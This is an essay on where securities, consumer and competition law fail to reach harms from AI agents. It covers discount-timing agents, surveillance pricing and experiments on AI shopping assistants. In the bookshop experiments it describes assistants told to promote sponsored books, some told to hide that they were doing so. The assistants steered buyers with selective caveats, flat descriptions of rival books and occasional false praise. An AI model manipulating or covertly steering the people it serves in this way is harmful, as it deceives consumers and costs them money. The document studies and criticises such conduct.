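# Harms from AI agents that securities and consumer law does not reach

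## How securities, consumer and competition law define a wrong

Three bodies of law set most of the limits on how people may make money from one another in markets. Securities law governs the issue and trading of shares, bonds and similar investments. Consumer law governs how businesses treat the people who buy from them. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, governs how rival firms compete and forbids them to conspire. Legislators and courts built all three around human sellers and traders. Businesses now delegate some selling and trading to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions such as buying, pricing or trading, with little human direction at each step. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, lists customer queries, refunds, product recommendations and marketing campaigns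 as typical tasks. An agent that searches widely for profit may cause other people losses in ways that no legislator foresaw.

Suppose a supermarket chain with 20 million customers puts an AI agent in charge of its special offers and instructs it to raise profit. The agent uses loyalty-card records to work out when each customer usually restocks coffee and washing powder, then sends the discounts a week after that date. Every price is accurate, every offer is genuine, and the chain has its customers' consent to use the records. Each customer pays $1.50 a year more than before, for a total of $30 million a year.

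No customer would sue over this. Hardly any would notice, and one who did would have to reconstruct a year of purchases and offers to prove a loss smaller than the court's filing fee. A class action, in which one lawsuit pools the claims of many people, addresses the small size of each claim, but it still requires a breach of some law, and it is hard to name one on these facts. This kind of loss is a diffuse harm, spread across so many people that each person's share is small even though the total may be large.

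In the example, the agent's means are assumed to be lawful. Whether they would actually be lawful depends on how the law defines a wrong, which varies considerably between fields of law.

### Securities fraud and manipulation

Section 10(b) of the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids manipulative and deceptive devices in securities trading and leaves the details to rules made by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main rule, Rule 10b-5, appears in the eCFR's *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948), part of the US government's online edition of federal regulations. It prohibits three kinds of conduct in connection with the purchase or sale of a security: using a scheme to defraud; misstating a material fact, or omitting one needed to keep other statements from being misleading; and engaging in a practice that "would operate as a fraud or deceit upon any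 person". A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would think it important.

The rule does not mention intent. The Supreme Court supplied that requirement, which it drew from the words "manipulative" and "deceptive" in the statute. An investor who sues for fraud must now prove six things:

1. a material misstatement or misleading omission by the defendant;
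2. scienter, the guilty state of mind, which means intent or in some courts recklessness;
3. a connection with the purchase or sale of a security;
4. reliance on the misstatement or omission;
5. an economic loss;
6. a causal link between the misstatement or omission and the loss.

When the SEC brings the case itself, it need not prove reliance or loss, but it must still prove scienter.

Market manipulation is closely related to fraud. It means trading or spreading information in a way that gives a false picture of supply, demand or price. For example, a trader might sell shares to himself through two accounts to make a dormant stock look actively traded. In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, Rauterberg (2025) names two principal requirements that both regulators and private plaintiffs must meet, which are scienter, here in the narrower sense of intent, and a "manipulative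 act". These requirements fit a human schemer well, but fit less well when a program has learned to distort a price without anyone intending it.

### Deception and unfairness

US consumer law rests on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The section, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2018), declares "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" unlawful. Deception and unfairness are separate wrongs with separate tests, so a practice may be unfair without being deceptive, or the reverse.

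The FTC (1983) set out the elements of deception in a policy statement to Congress. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it probably affects what the consumer buys or does. The elements do not include scienter, and the agency does not have to show that any consumer was actually misled.

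The FTC judges whether an advertisement is deceptive by how a reasonable consumer would understand it. A seller is not liable for every odd misreading, so a bakery may sell Danish pastry under that name even if a few people believe it all comes from Denmark. But if a seller targets children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand the advertisement. It also considers the impression left by the whole advertisement, so accurate small print may not be enough to correct a false headline.

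Two limits in the same statement bear on diffuse harm. First, omitting information that would help the buyer is deceptive only if the silence makes something else misleading. Second, where a product is cheap, often bought and easy to judge, the agency examines a practice closely before it brings a complaint, reasoning that a seller who depends on repeat custom has little to gain from lying. That reasoning is sensible for lies about how coffee tastes, but less reassuring where the seller gains from something the buyer cannot easily judge, such as the timing of discounts. The supermarket in the example makes no claim about timing, so a deception case against it looks weak. The case would look stronger if the chain advertised its offers as "chosen to save you money".

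Unfairness needs no misleading statement. Under the test in the U.S. Code, the FTC may call a practice unfair only if

1. it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves; and
3. benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

The FTC had explained these tests in a letter to two senators in 1980. Substantial injury usually means a loss of money or an unwarranted risk to health or safety, but hurt feelings ordinarily do not count. According to a footnote, an injury may also be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people". The test can therefore cover diffuse harm, and the supermarket's 30 million dollars could well meet this requirement.

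The requirement that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury is harder to meet. The FTC expects people to compare products and reject those that don't suit them, and it intervenes when a seller creates or takes advantage of an obstacle to free choice. For example, one company's servicemen took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services, and other sellers promoted fraudulent cures to cancer patients. The supermarket's customers face no such obstacle, and they could shop elsewhere or stock up during a discount. The FTC might answer that consumers cannot avoid a pattern that nobody can see. In the same letter, the agency concedes that hiring experts to test every product, or suing for damages, may be too expensive to be practical for an individual consumer. The point is arguable, but the chain seems to have the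 stronger argument.

If the FTC did win, the consequences would be mild at first. The agency's basic remedy is an order to stop. Civil penalties under Section 5 apply only to firms that disobey such an order, knowingly break a specific FTC rule, or continue a practice they know the agency has condemned in a contested case against someone else. A firm whose agent invents a practice will usually have done none of these things the first time. Customers cannot sue under Section 5, although many state consumer statutes let them sue.

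### The EU's average consumer

The European Union's counterpart is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers dealings between businesses and consumers before, during and after a sale. According to Terryn and Martos Marquez, in *AI and Consumer Protection*, a practice is unfair under the directive's general test if it is contrary to "professional diligence", roughly the care and honesty one may expect of a trader, and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. The directive also prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that lead the average consumer into a decision he or she would not otherwise have taken. A misleading practice deceives, or is likely to deceive, by what the trader says or leaves out. An aggressive practice uses coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the consumer's freedom of choice. The directive also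 includes a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances.

In EU law, the average consumer is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". A court may instead apply the standard of a vulnerable group if the trader could reasonably foresee how the practice would affect that group. Terryn and Martos Marquez report the criticism that the average-consumer benchmark ignores the ordinary biases of real shoppers and so leaves room for firms to exploit them, which AI makes far easier. They also doubt that anyone can say in advance when the use of AI amounts to "undue influence".

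On paper, the EU test is wider than the American one in one respect, because it depends on whether a practice distorts people's decisions and not on whether its benefits outweigh the injury. A court applying it to the supermarket would probably focus mainly on whether professional diligence includes any duty to time discounts for the customer's convenience, which is far from obvious.

### Cartel agreements

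Of the wrongs that competition law defines, the cartel matters most for pricing agents. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by their trade associations and "concerted practices" whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Both laws require at least two independent firms, some form of agreement or coordination between them, a restraint on competition, and an effect on trade between states. For plain price-fixing, the authorities do not have to show that prices rose, because the agreement is itself the offence.

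Liability under both provisions therefore depends on an agreement. The supermarket in the example decides on its offers alone, so neither provision applies. Rivals that keep prices up only by watching and responding to one another's moves have not agreed to anything either, and pricing agents may be able to do the same. Section 5 of the FTC Act also bans "unfair methods of competition", a looser phrase that the FTC interprets in light of the purposes and spirit of the antitrust laws. How far it extends beyond agreements has long been disputed.

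Firms remain subject to these laws when they delegate work to an AI agent. The CMA tells businesses that under British consumer law they are as responsible for what an AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent, and that a breach can cost up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The American position is similar. The FTC (2026) has proposed a policy statement under which AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving consumers. The proposal, which was open for comment until 31 July 2026, concerns political slant rather than money. But Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a law firm's note, points to an express statement in the proposal that AI products and services are not exempt from Section 5. In consumer law, at least, someone can usually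 be held responsible for what an agent does, and the harder task is to establish that the agent's conduct was a legal wrong.

### Known harms, rules and standards

Lawmakers and regulators wrote much of this law after people had already been harmed. In 1942 SEC lawyers in Boston learned that a company president was talking down his company's earnings while he bought its shares. The Securities Act of 1933 prohibited fraud by sellers, but no regulation covered fraud by buyers, so the SEC wrote Rule 10b-5. Similarly, the FTC Act of 1914 at first banned only unfair methods of competition. Congress added unfair and deceptive practices in 1938 to give injured consumers the same standing as injured competitors. Terryn and Martos Marquez recount that consumer protection rules in Europe date mainly from the 1950s onwards, after mass consumption had made the need for them clear.

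There are good reasons why laws follow the practices they prohibit. A legislature has to describe what it prohibits, and it can hardly describe a practice that nobody has tried. People also deserve to know beforehand what they can be penalized for. Finally, legislators act on complaints, and people rarely complain about diffuse harms because they rarely know they have been harmed.

Legislators know that they cannot foresee everything, so they write some provisions loosely enough to cover conduct they did not anticipate. Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule settles in advance which conduct is unlawful, leaving only the facts to check. For example, the U.S. Code's section on consumer reviews voids any term in a standard-form contract that forbids the customer to review the product or charges a fee for doing so. A standard, such as the unfairness test, states the quality that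 makes conduct unlawful and leaves a court or agency to decide later what has that quality.

A seller can avoid the rule on reviews almost as easily as it can obey it, by putting no such term in its contracts and inviting reviews only from customers who seem pleased. Section 5 of the FTC Act may still apply to that seller. Congress intended the Act to work this way. The 1914 conference report said that a legislature which tried to define every unfair practice "would undertake an endless task". The FTC has likewise said that a complete list would quickly go out of date or leave loopholes for easy evasion.

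These standards are a substantial answer to the claim that AI agents will outpace the law, but they have narrowed over time. In 1964 the FTC considered whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral or unscrupulous, and whether it substantially injured consumers, competitors or other businesses. In the 1980 letter it dropped immorality as a separate ground, because truly unethical conduct nearly always injures consumers or violates public policy as well. In 1994 Congress wrote the three-part test into the statute and provided that public policy may not be the main basis for a finding of unfairness. The test now covers only injury to consumers, so a practice is not unfair merely because it seems unethical or costs other businesses money.

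Standards also work slowly, because somebody has to notice the conduct, bring a case and persuade a judge. Until then, neither the firm nor its customers can be sure whether the conduct is lawful. The FTC admitted that the uncertainty had been "honestly troublesome" for some businesses.

### Missing rules, missing elements and missing proof

When an AI agent does harm and nobody can hold its owner to account, the cause may be any of three shortfalls.

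A missing rule is a gap in which no rule forbids the conduct. A new practice falls into this gap only if no statute specifically forbids it and it also does not breach the open standard of unfairness or, in the EU, professional diligence. The supermarket's calendar of offers is a plausible example in the United States but an uncertain one in Europe.

A missing element is a gap in which a rule covers the kind of conduct but one thing the rule requires is absent. For example, scienter is missing if a trading program moves a price as a manipulator would but no person intended it. Agreement is missing if pricing programs hold prices at a cartel's level but the firms have not agreed to anything.

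Missing proof is a failure of enforcement, whereas missing rules and missing elements are gaps in the law itself. The law already forbids the conduct, but the authorities cannot detect it or cannot prove it. Suppose that a sales agent lies to one customer in ten thousand, in private chats that nobody saves. Each lie breaks Section 5, but the FTC may never hear of any of them. A legislature could respond with record-keeping duties, inspections or a bigger budget, without changing what counts as a wrong. The distinction also matters for the design of agents. An agent that reliably obeyed the law would not tell the undetectable lie, but it could still exploit a missing rule or a missing element without breaking the law.

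Rauterberg writes that the elements of manipulation may be difficult to prove for some trading algorithms "both in theory and practice". An outsider who sees only the trades may be unable to tell whether the element of intent is missing, or whether a trader did intend the result and only the proof is missing because the program hides that intent.

The law should still permit some of these losses. When a bakery opens across the street and sells better bread for less, the old bakery loses money, perhaps all of it, and the law is right to do nothing. Competition is meant to benefit customers, and a law that protected the old bakery would do so at their expense. The unfairness test accounts for this by weighing benefits against injury. The FTC letter gives the example of a seller who leaves out complex technical data, which makes it harder for the buyer to choose but may also lower the price.

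Most of the supermarket's 30 million dollars is a transfer from customers to shareholders, which is not enough to establish a wrong either. If the chain used the money to cut its everyday prices, customers might end up no worse off. But if they get nothing in return and have no realistic way to notice, there is a fair case for the law to address it. The answer depends on who lost, what they or anyone else got in return, and whether they could have avoided the loss.

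How an agent would treat such a case depends on what its developers build it to respect. A law-following agent refuses illegal orders and illegal means, but law-following implies nothing about lawful harm. A harm-avoiding agent counts harm to others as a reason against an action even if the action is lawful. Supporters of law-following would rather have legislatures than developers decide which harms count, while critics object to the lawful harms it allows. If the supermarket's scheme is lawful, a law-following agent has no reason to drop it, whereas a harm-avoiding agent does, although the definition leaves open how much $1.50 a head should weigh against the chain's profit.

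## A shopping chatbot that steers buyers without lying

The supermarket in the earlier example profits from the timing of its discounts. A shop could profit just as quietly if its sales chatbot praised the products that earn the shop the most and said little about the others. Human salespeople have long done this, and the law mostly permits it as long as they do not lie.

Legal scholars have worried about such selling since at least 1999, when Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar gave the name "market manipulation" to the way companies exploit the limits of consumers' thinking. The term has a different meaning in securities law. One example is the price of $9.99, which shoppers see as closer to $9 than to $10. *Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) applies the idea to firms that study their customers closely and personalise what each one sees. According to the paper, these firms can discover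 a particular person's weakness and even trigger it, whereas the $9.99 price is the same for every shopper.

Calo argues that software can change what people choose with hardly any outright lies, and that fitting the message to the individual makes it work better. Experiments now give good support to the first claim but much less to the second.

### The bookshop experiments

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and methods recorded in advance. The 2,012 participants were Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book from a real catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced at $7.40 on average, and expected to receive it afterwards. Some used an ordinary search page. The rest chatted with a shopping assistant running on one of five leading models of the time, including OpenAI's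 GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

The software picked one book in five at random and treated it as sponsored. The researchers then varied how the shop promoted it:

- **Search placement:** the search page listed sponsored books at the top, without a label.
- **Chat placement:** the assistant showed the sponsored book first but described all the books neutrally.
- **Persuasion:** the researchers instructed the assistant to persuade participants to choose the sponsored book.
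- **Labelled persuasion:** the assistant had the same aim, but the researchers warned participants that it would promote some products, and sponsored books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Concealed persuasion:** the researchers instructed the assistant to persuade participants and to hide that it was doing so.

Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books it favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Participants could also give up their book for $1. They made that choice twice, before and after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored.

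| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book | Change in keep rate after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
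| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Participants using the search page did not pick sponsored books measurably more often than the 20% expected by chance. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no clear difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect with all five models. Participants then chose a sponsored book between 47.6% of the time, with GPT-5.2, and 67.9%, with Claude Opus 4.5, although the differences between models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

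The label and warning lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so labels may help somewhat, but they clearly did not cancel the effect. The 35.1% detection score in this condition is harder to interpret. Participants who had been warned about promotion and could see the labels might reasonably have answered that there was no bias, since the shop had been open about it, so the score does not mean that two-thirds of them overlooked the labels.

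### How the assistants steered people

To find out what the assistants had actually done, Salvi and colleagues sorted their descriptions of books into eleven strategies. Six of these promote a book:

- using more enthusiastic language than the catalogue description warrants;
- citing the book's popularity as a reason to read it;
- connecting the book to the user's stated tastes;
- presenting praise that the catalogue cannot confirm as established fact;
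- making claims that the catalogue shows to be false;
- treating sponsorship as a sign of quality.

The other five strategies make a book sound worse: adding caveats, describing it flatly, comparing it unfavourably with another book, reporting criticism that cannot be confirmed from the catalogue, and making false criticisms. Three AI models coded the conversations, and a strategy counted as present only if all three agreed.

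For example, a chatbot could favor a sponsored book without saying anything untrue. If a reader asks for an absorbing historical novel, it might write a warm paragraph about that book and how well it suits the request. It might describe one rival as "a novel about a family in wartime France" and another as "well written, though slow in places".

In the persuasion condition, the assistants used enthusiastic language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for unsponsored ones, and appealed to the user's tastes 65 points more often. They gave caveats 55 points more often for unsponsored books, and flat descriptions 42 points more often. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one.

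Demonstrably false praise was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books, so at least 3% of sponsored descriptions contained it. Praise that the catalogue could neither confirm nor contradict was 43 points more common, and some of it may also have been false. The assistants seem to have been mostly selective, often careless about evidence and occasionally untruthful.

The assistant's steering does not seem to have depended on falsehoods. Salvi and colleagues compared conversations in which the assistant used each strategy to different degrees. The strategies most strongly linked to choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the alternatives and flat descriptions of them, followed by appeals to the user's tastes. False praise showed no significant link, although it was too rare for a precise estimate. These are correlations, because the models decided when to use each strategy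 and may have used more caveats in conversations where users were more willing to follow advice.

### Which conditions would break the law

The table shows the likely result under current law if a retailer treated its customers as the researchers treated the participants, and publishers paid for the sponsored places.

| Conduct | Deception and hidden advertising (US and EU) | Unfairness (US) | Professional diligence (EU) | Article 5 of the EU AI Act |
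|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled placement | Breach in the EU, probable breach in the US | Probably lawful | Probable breach | Lawful |
| Unlabelled persuasion | Breach | Arguable | Probable breach | Probably lawful |
| Concealed persuasion | Breach, but hard to detect | Arguable | Probable breach | Probably lawful |
| Labelled persuasion, as in the experiment | Breach where claims are false or unsupported | Probably lawful | Arguable | Probably lawful |
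| Labelled persuasion with only true statements | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Arguable | Probably lawful |

The unlabelled conditions are the easiest to judge. An assistant that presents itself as a helpful guide implies that nobody has paid for its advice, so failing to disclose sponsorship is deceptive under US law. The FTC takes the same position on advertisements that look like independent content. The EU's directive on unfair practices treats hiding a commercial purpose as a misleading omission, and its blacklist includes search results that conceal paid placement. A retailer that used the experiment's search page would therefore break the law in Europe, even though the page changed hardly anyone's choice.

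Concealed persuasion is just as unlawful, but proof of it may be missing. Participants noticed bias about as rarely as they did on the search page, so customers are unlikely to complain. The retailer's written instruction to hide the persuasion would be strong evidence if an investigator obtained it. But if a sales agent had instead learned from experience that subtle steering works, no such instruction would exist.

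Labelling the persuasion removes most, but not all, of the case for deception. The assistants still made some false claims, and they occasionally told participants that a book's sponsorship reflected its quality, when the software had chosen the sponsored books at random. Unconfirmed praise is also risky for a retailer, because the FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims.

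A careful retailer could correct all this by keeping the label and limiting the assistant to true statements, and still instruct it to sell the sponsored book. Nobody has tested exactly that version, but much of the effect would probably remain, because the strategies most closely linked to success were caveats and flat descriptions, which require no falsehoods. An agent built only to follow the law would have no reason to object to selling this way.

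The remaining objection in the United States, unfairness, looks weak. Someone would first have to show that the buyers lost anything. The buyers had also been warned, and could have asked for more detail about the other books or shopped elsewhere. The FTC might reply that a warning does little if more than half of the people who receive it still choose the promoted product. That argument is reasonable, but to accept it a court would have to treat ordinary salesmanship as an obstacle to free choice.

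A claimant has a stronger argument under the EU's general test. A rise from one choice in five to more than one in two is good evidence that the practice influenced people's decisions. A court would still have to find that the practice appreciably impaired their ability to make an informed decision, and that a diligent trader would not have used it. Neither point is settled, and the planned Digital Fairness Act may change the answer.

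The United States probably has no rule against a chatbot steering buyers when the steering is truthful and labelled. Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are necessary but far from sufficient. They suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims, auditing the instructions that firms give their assistants, or restricting particular techniques.

### Persuasion, manipulation and the EU AI Act

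Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, was written with manipulation in mind. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide the prohibition into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
2. the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
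3. the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently;
4. the decision causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A shopping assistant plainly meets the requirement of use. Whether it uses a prohibited technique depends on the line between persuasion and manipulation. The guidelines describe manipulative techniques as those that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy and free choice, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities.

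One way to apply this is to ask whether the seller gives the buyer a reason to consider or interferes with the buyer's judgment. "This has the slow-burning mystery you asked for" is a reason, and the buyer can check it against the book's description. A deliberately dull sentence about a better book gives the buyer nothing to check and no sign that anything is missing. By this test, much of the praise in the experiment was persuasion, while the neglect of the other books was closer to manipulation, even where every word was accurate. The guidelines come close to this view when they list misdirection (drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content) as an example of a subliminal technique.

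The distinction may also help explain why the label had so little effect. It marked the sponsored book, but the strategies most closely linked to success targeted the unlabeled books.

The prohibition does not require intent, which is often missing when software causes the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the policy organisation Future of Privacy Forum, recounts that the Commission's first proposal covered only systems intended to modify behaviour, and that the final text extended to unintended effects. According to the European Commission, the prohibition can therefore apply to a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data even if nobody intended it to.

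However, they kept a high threshold of harm. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that significant harm includes financial and economic harm and that its severity and context matter. Buying a second-best $7 book is far from severe harm. A claimant probably could not rely on the word "group" to argue that millions of small losses are significant in total. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that legislators added groups to prevent discriminatory effects, and the Commission wants the prohibitions interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high, at up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act leaves consumer law fully in force, so conduct that Article 5 does not prohibit may still be an unfair practice.

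### What the buyers lost

There is a serious case that the buyers lost nothing. If the assistants had talked people into books they did not want, more buyers should have taken the dollar instead of keeping the book. The keep rate was slightly higher after persuasion than after search, and the margin of error makes a fall of more than about 5 points unlikely. Persuaded participants were just as confident that their book suited them. After the debriefing, the keep rate fell by only about 5 points, and most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. On this reading, the assistants helped people find one of several books they would have enjoyed, and a publisher paid for the recommendation.

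The evidence supports a small loss better than no loss. The 5 points are a share of all participants, most of whom had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. About 152 people in the persuasion condition had kept their book. After learning in the debriefing how the shop had obtained their choice, 26 of them valued it less and switched to the cash. That is roughly one in six, compared with about one in thirteen on the search page.

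The dollar is also the wrong comparison, because it shows only whether a participant thought the book was worth more than $1. The cost of steering is the difference in value between that book and the one the participant would otherwise have chosen. A typical difference of 30 cents would hardly show up in the comparison with $1, but would total $30 million over 100 million sales.

The software chose the sponsored book at random from the five closest matches to the request, which probably also kept the loss down, because on average the sponsored book was as suitable as the other four. In a real shop, the sellers with the highest margins can pay the most for promotion, and their products may be worse value.

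Publishers of unsponsored books would have lost a great deal, whatever the effect on buyers. Their books' share of choices fell by half, from 77.6% on the search page to 38.8% with persuasion. The American unfairness test does not count that loss. But if publishers had to pay to keep the assistant from neglecting their books, some of the expense might eventually reach readers through higher prices.

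The experiments' design limits all of these estimates. Participants spent none of their own money, shopped once and bought only books. Salvi and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to electronics or financial products, where a bad choice costs much more. They also told the models to persuade, so the results show what a retailer could do deliberately but are not evidence that an agent told only to raise sales would discover the same methods.

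### How AI compares with expert persuaders

One could argue that consumer law has long coped with shop assistants who steer buyers without lying, and that a chatbot no better at it would pose no new problem. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, though on political opinions and charity rather than shopping. In four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people held text conversations with AI models or with humans, who included the winners of a persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers.

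The debaters raised people's agreement with a British policy proposal by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI raised it by 4.6 points more, even though the debaters were paid to prepare, chose their own topics and could win cash prizes. AI also beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. In the experiment closest to a sale, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

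The AI models' advantage over coached debaters seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted them to messages of human length, sent at human speed, the number fell to about 12 and the advantage disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were wrong. Buyers will not reliably notice false claims, so regulators have to. A seller with many true claims to make may lose very little persuasiveness by avoiding false ones.

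AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and Hackenburg and colleagues could not detect any effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months. This fading is less reassuring for commerce than for politics, because a seller only needs the buyer to stay persuaded until the payment goes through.

The donation result weakens the argument that a sales chatbot is only a tireless version of a human salesperson, but it cannot be applied directly to shopping. The sums were tiny, the participants were paid volunteers, and the study did not include experienced salespeople, who might do better than canvassers in a text chat.

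### Whether tailoring adds anything

None of these results required a psychological profile of each person's weaknesses, so general persuasion is evidently powerful without one. The bookshop assistants had only what participants typed, and when they appealed to someone's tastes they were mostly doing what a good bookseller does. In the main experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the models followed a general strategy of supplying information, and their advantage was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups.

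The bookshop data offer some evidence that tailoring the message to the user helps sell sponsored books. A sponsored book was more likely to be chosen when the assistant connected it, and not its rivals, to the user's stated preferences. The estimated chance was 11.8 percentage points higher when the assistant did this for every sponsored book and no other than when it treated sponsored and other books equally. But when Salvi and colleagues also controlled for the length and style of the descriptions, the estimate fell to 10.2 points and narrowly lost statistical significance. Participants with clear preferences may also have been easier both to write for and to please, which would produce the same pattern even if tailoring had no effect.

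Calo was concerned about a more intrusive practice, in which a firm learns when a particular person is tired, lonely or short of money and adjusts its pitch to suit. The European Commission cites personalised messages based on an individual's data as an example of a manipulative technique, but only where they lead to significant harm. To measure what such tailoring adds, researchers would have to give the same sales assistant a customer's real profile in some conversations and a stranger's profile in others, and compare what people bought. Neither team did this, so the part of Calo's argument about individual weaknesses remains plausible but untested by their experiments.

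## Bargaining and pricing when one side's agent knows more

A firm that knows its customers well can adjust its prices as well as its sales pitch. It would most like to know each customer's reservation price, the highest price that person would pay. Market traders have long guessed this from clothes, accents and haste. An AI agent with a record of someone's purchases, location and browsing may guess better, and can do so for millions of people who learn nothing about the seller in return.

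### Who gains from a personalised price

Suppose a shop buys headphones for $20 a pair and has two possible customers. Ruth would pay up to $90 and Dan up to $60. If the shop must charge both the same price, its best price is $60, because at $90 it would sell only to Ruth. Now suppose the shop's agent estimates each person's limit and charges $5 less, in case the estimate is slightly high. Ruth pays $25 more than before, Dan pays $5 less, and the shop earns an extra $20.

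The result changes if Dan would pay only $45. The shop's best single price is then $90, so Dan doesn't buy. With personalised prices, Dan gets his headphones, Ruth pays $5 less and the shop still earns more.

| Dan's limit | Pricing | Ruth pays | Dan pays | Shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | Single price | $60 | $60 | $80 |
| $60 | Personalised | $85 | $55 | $100 |
| $45 | Single price | $90 | Does not buy | $70 |
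| $45 | Personalised | $85 | $40 | $85 |

When Dan's limit is $60, personalised pricing only moves money, mostly from Ruth to the shop, but when his limit is $45, it creates an extra sale. The total harm is open to dispute because it depends on how many people a single price would shut out. For staples such as bread and washing powder, which nearly everyone buys anyway, personalised pricing seems more likely to just transfer money.

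Ruth may be willing to pay more than Dan because she is in a hurry or lives far from another shop, even if she is no richer. If a rival sells the same headphones for $60 and she checks, the agent cannot charge her $85, so the people who lose most are those who do not or cannot compare prices.

### Evidence from real shops

Surveillance pricing is the usual American name for setting prices using customers' personal data. In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies that sell pricing and customer-profiling tools to explain their products. Six months later, FTC staff (2025) summarised documents from six of them, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. The six had at least 250 clients in total, including grocers, clothes shops and hardware stores.

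Some of the tools set prices for a whole store or group of stores. Others sort individual customers into segments and decide who sees which discount or product. They can draw on a customer's location, past purchases, and even how far they scroll down a page. Several companies claimed that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2–5%, and several claimed that margins rose by 1–4%. These are sellers' claims about their own products, and margins can also rise because costs fall.

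One of the staff's examples closely resembles the supermarket that times its discounts. A pharmacy could send discount codes to occasional customers who might drift away, but not to regular customers, who would probably buy anyway. The regulars would then pay more than if everyone received the code. In another example, a shop infers from an order of infant formula with fast delivery that the buyer is a rushed parent who will not quibble over price.

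Both examples, like all the others, are hypothetical, according to BCLP's *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025), a law firm's note. Some of the companies also denied that their tools set individual prices. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson, joined by another commissioner, accused the outgoing majority of rushing out the summaries to get a press release before the change of president. The study is good evidence that such tools are on sale and have many buyers, but it does not report how many shoppers paid more because of them.

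In an audit of the American grocery-delivery company Instacart, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and two partner groups had nearly 400 volunteers in four cities shop for the same baskets at the same shops and the same time. According to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026), 74% of the items had at least two prices, and one Seattle supermarket had five prices for the same box of crackers. Prices for a single product differed by as much as 23%. The auditors estimated that the differences could cost a household of four $1,200 a year.

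Instacart called the differences negligible and said they came from randomised tests, not surveillance pricing. If the prices were random, the annual estimate is probably too high for most households, since a family would get some low prices too. But random tests are a standard way to learn how customers respond to price, which a firm needs to know before it can personalise prices well. Instacart ended the programme within days of the report. It still lets retailers and food brands test promotions on customers, according to Consumer Reports' *Statement on the signing of Maryland’s Protection from Predatory Pricing Act* (2026).

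The audit shows that shoppers can unknowingly pay different prices at the same moment, but it does not establish that personal data determined who paid more.

### Inference from lawful data

In an ordinary sale, neither side has a general duty to reveal its reservation price. A house buyer willing to pay $400,000 may offer $350,000 without disclosing that limit, and the seller may try to guess it. The sale is not fraudulent just because one side guesses better than the other.

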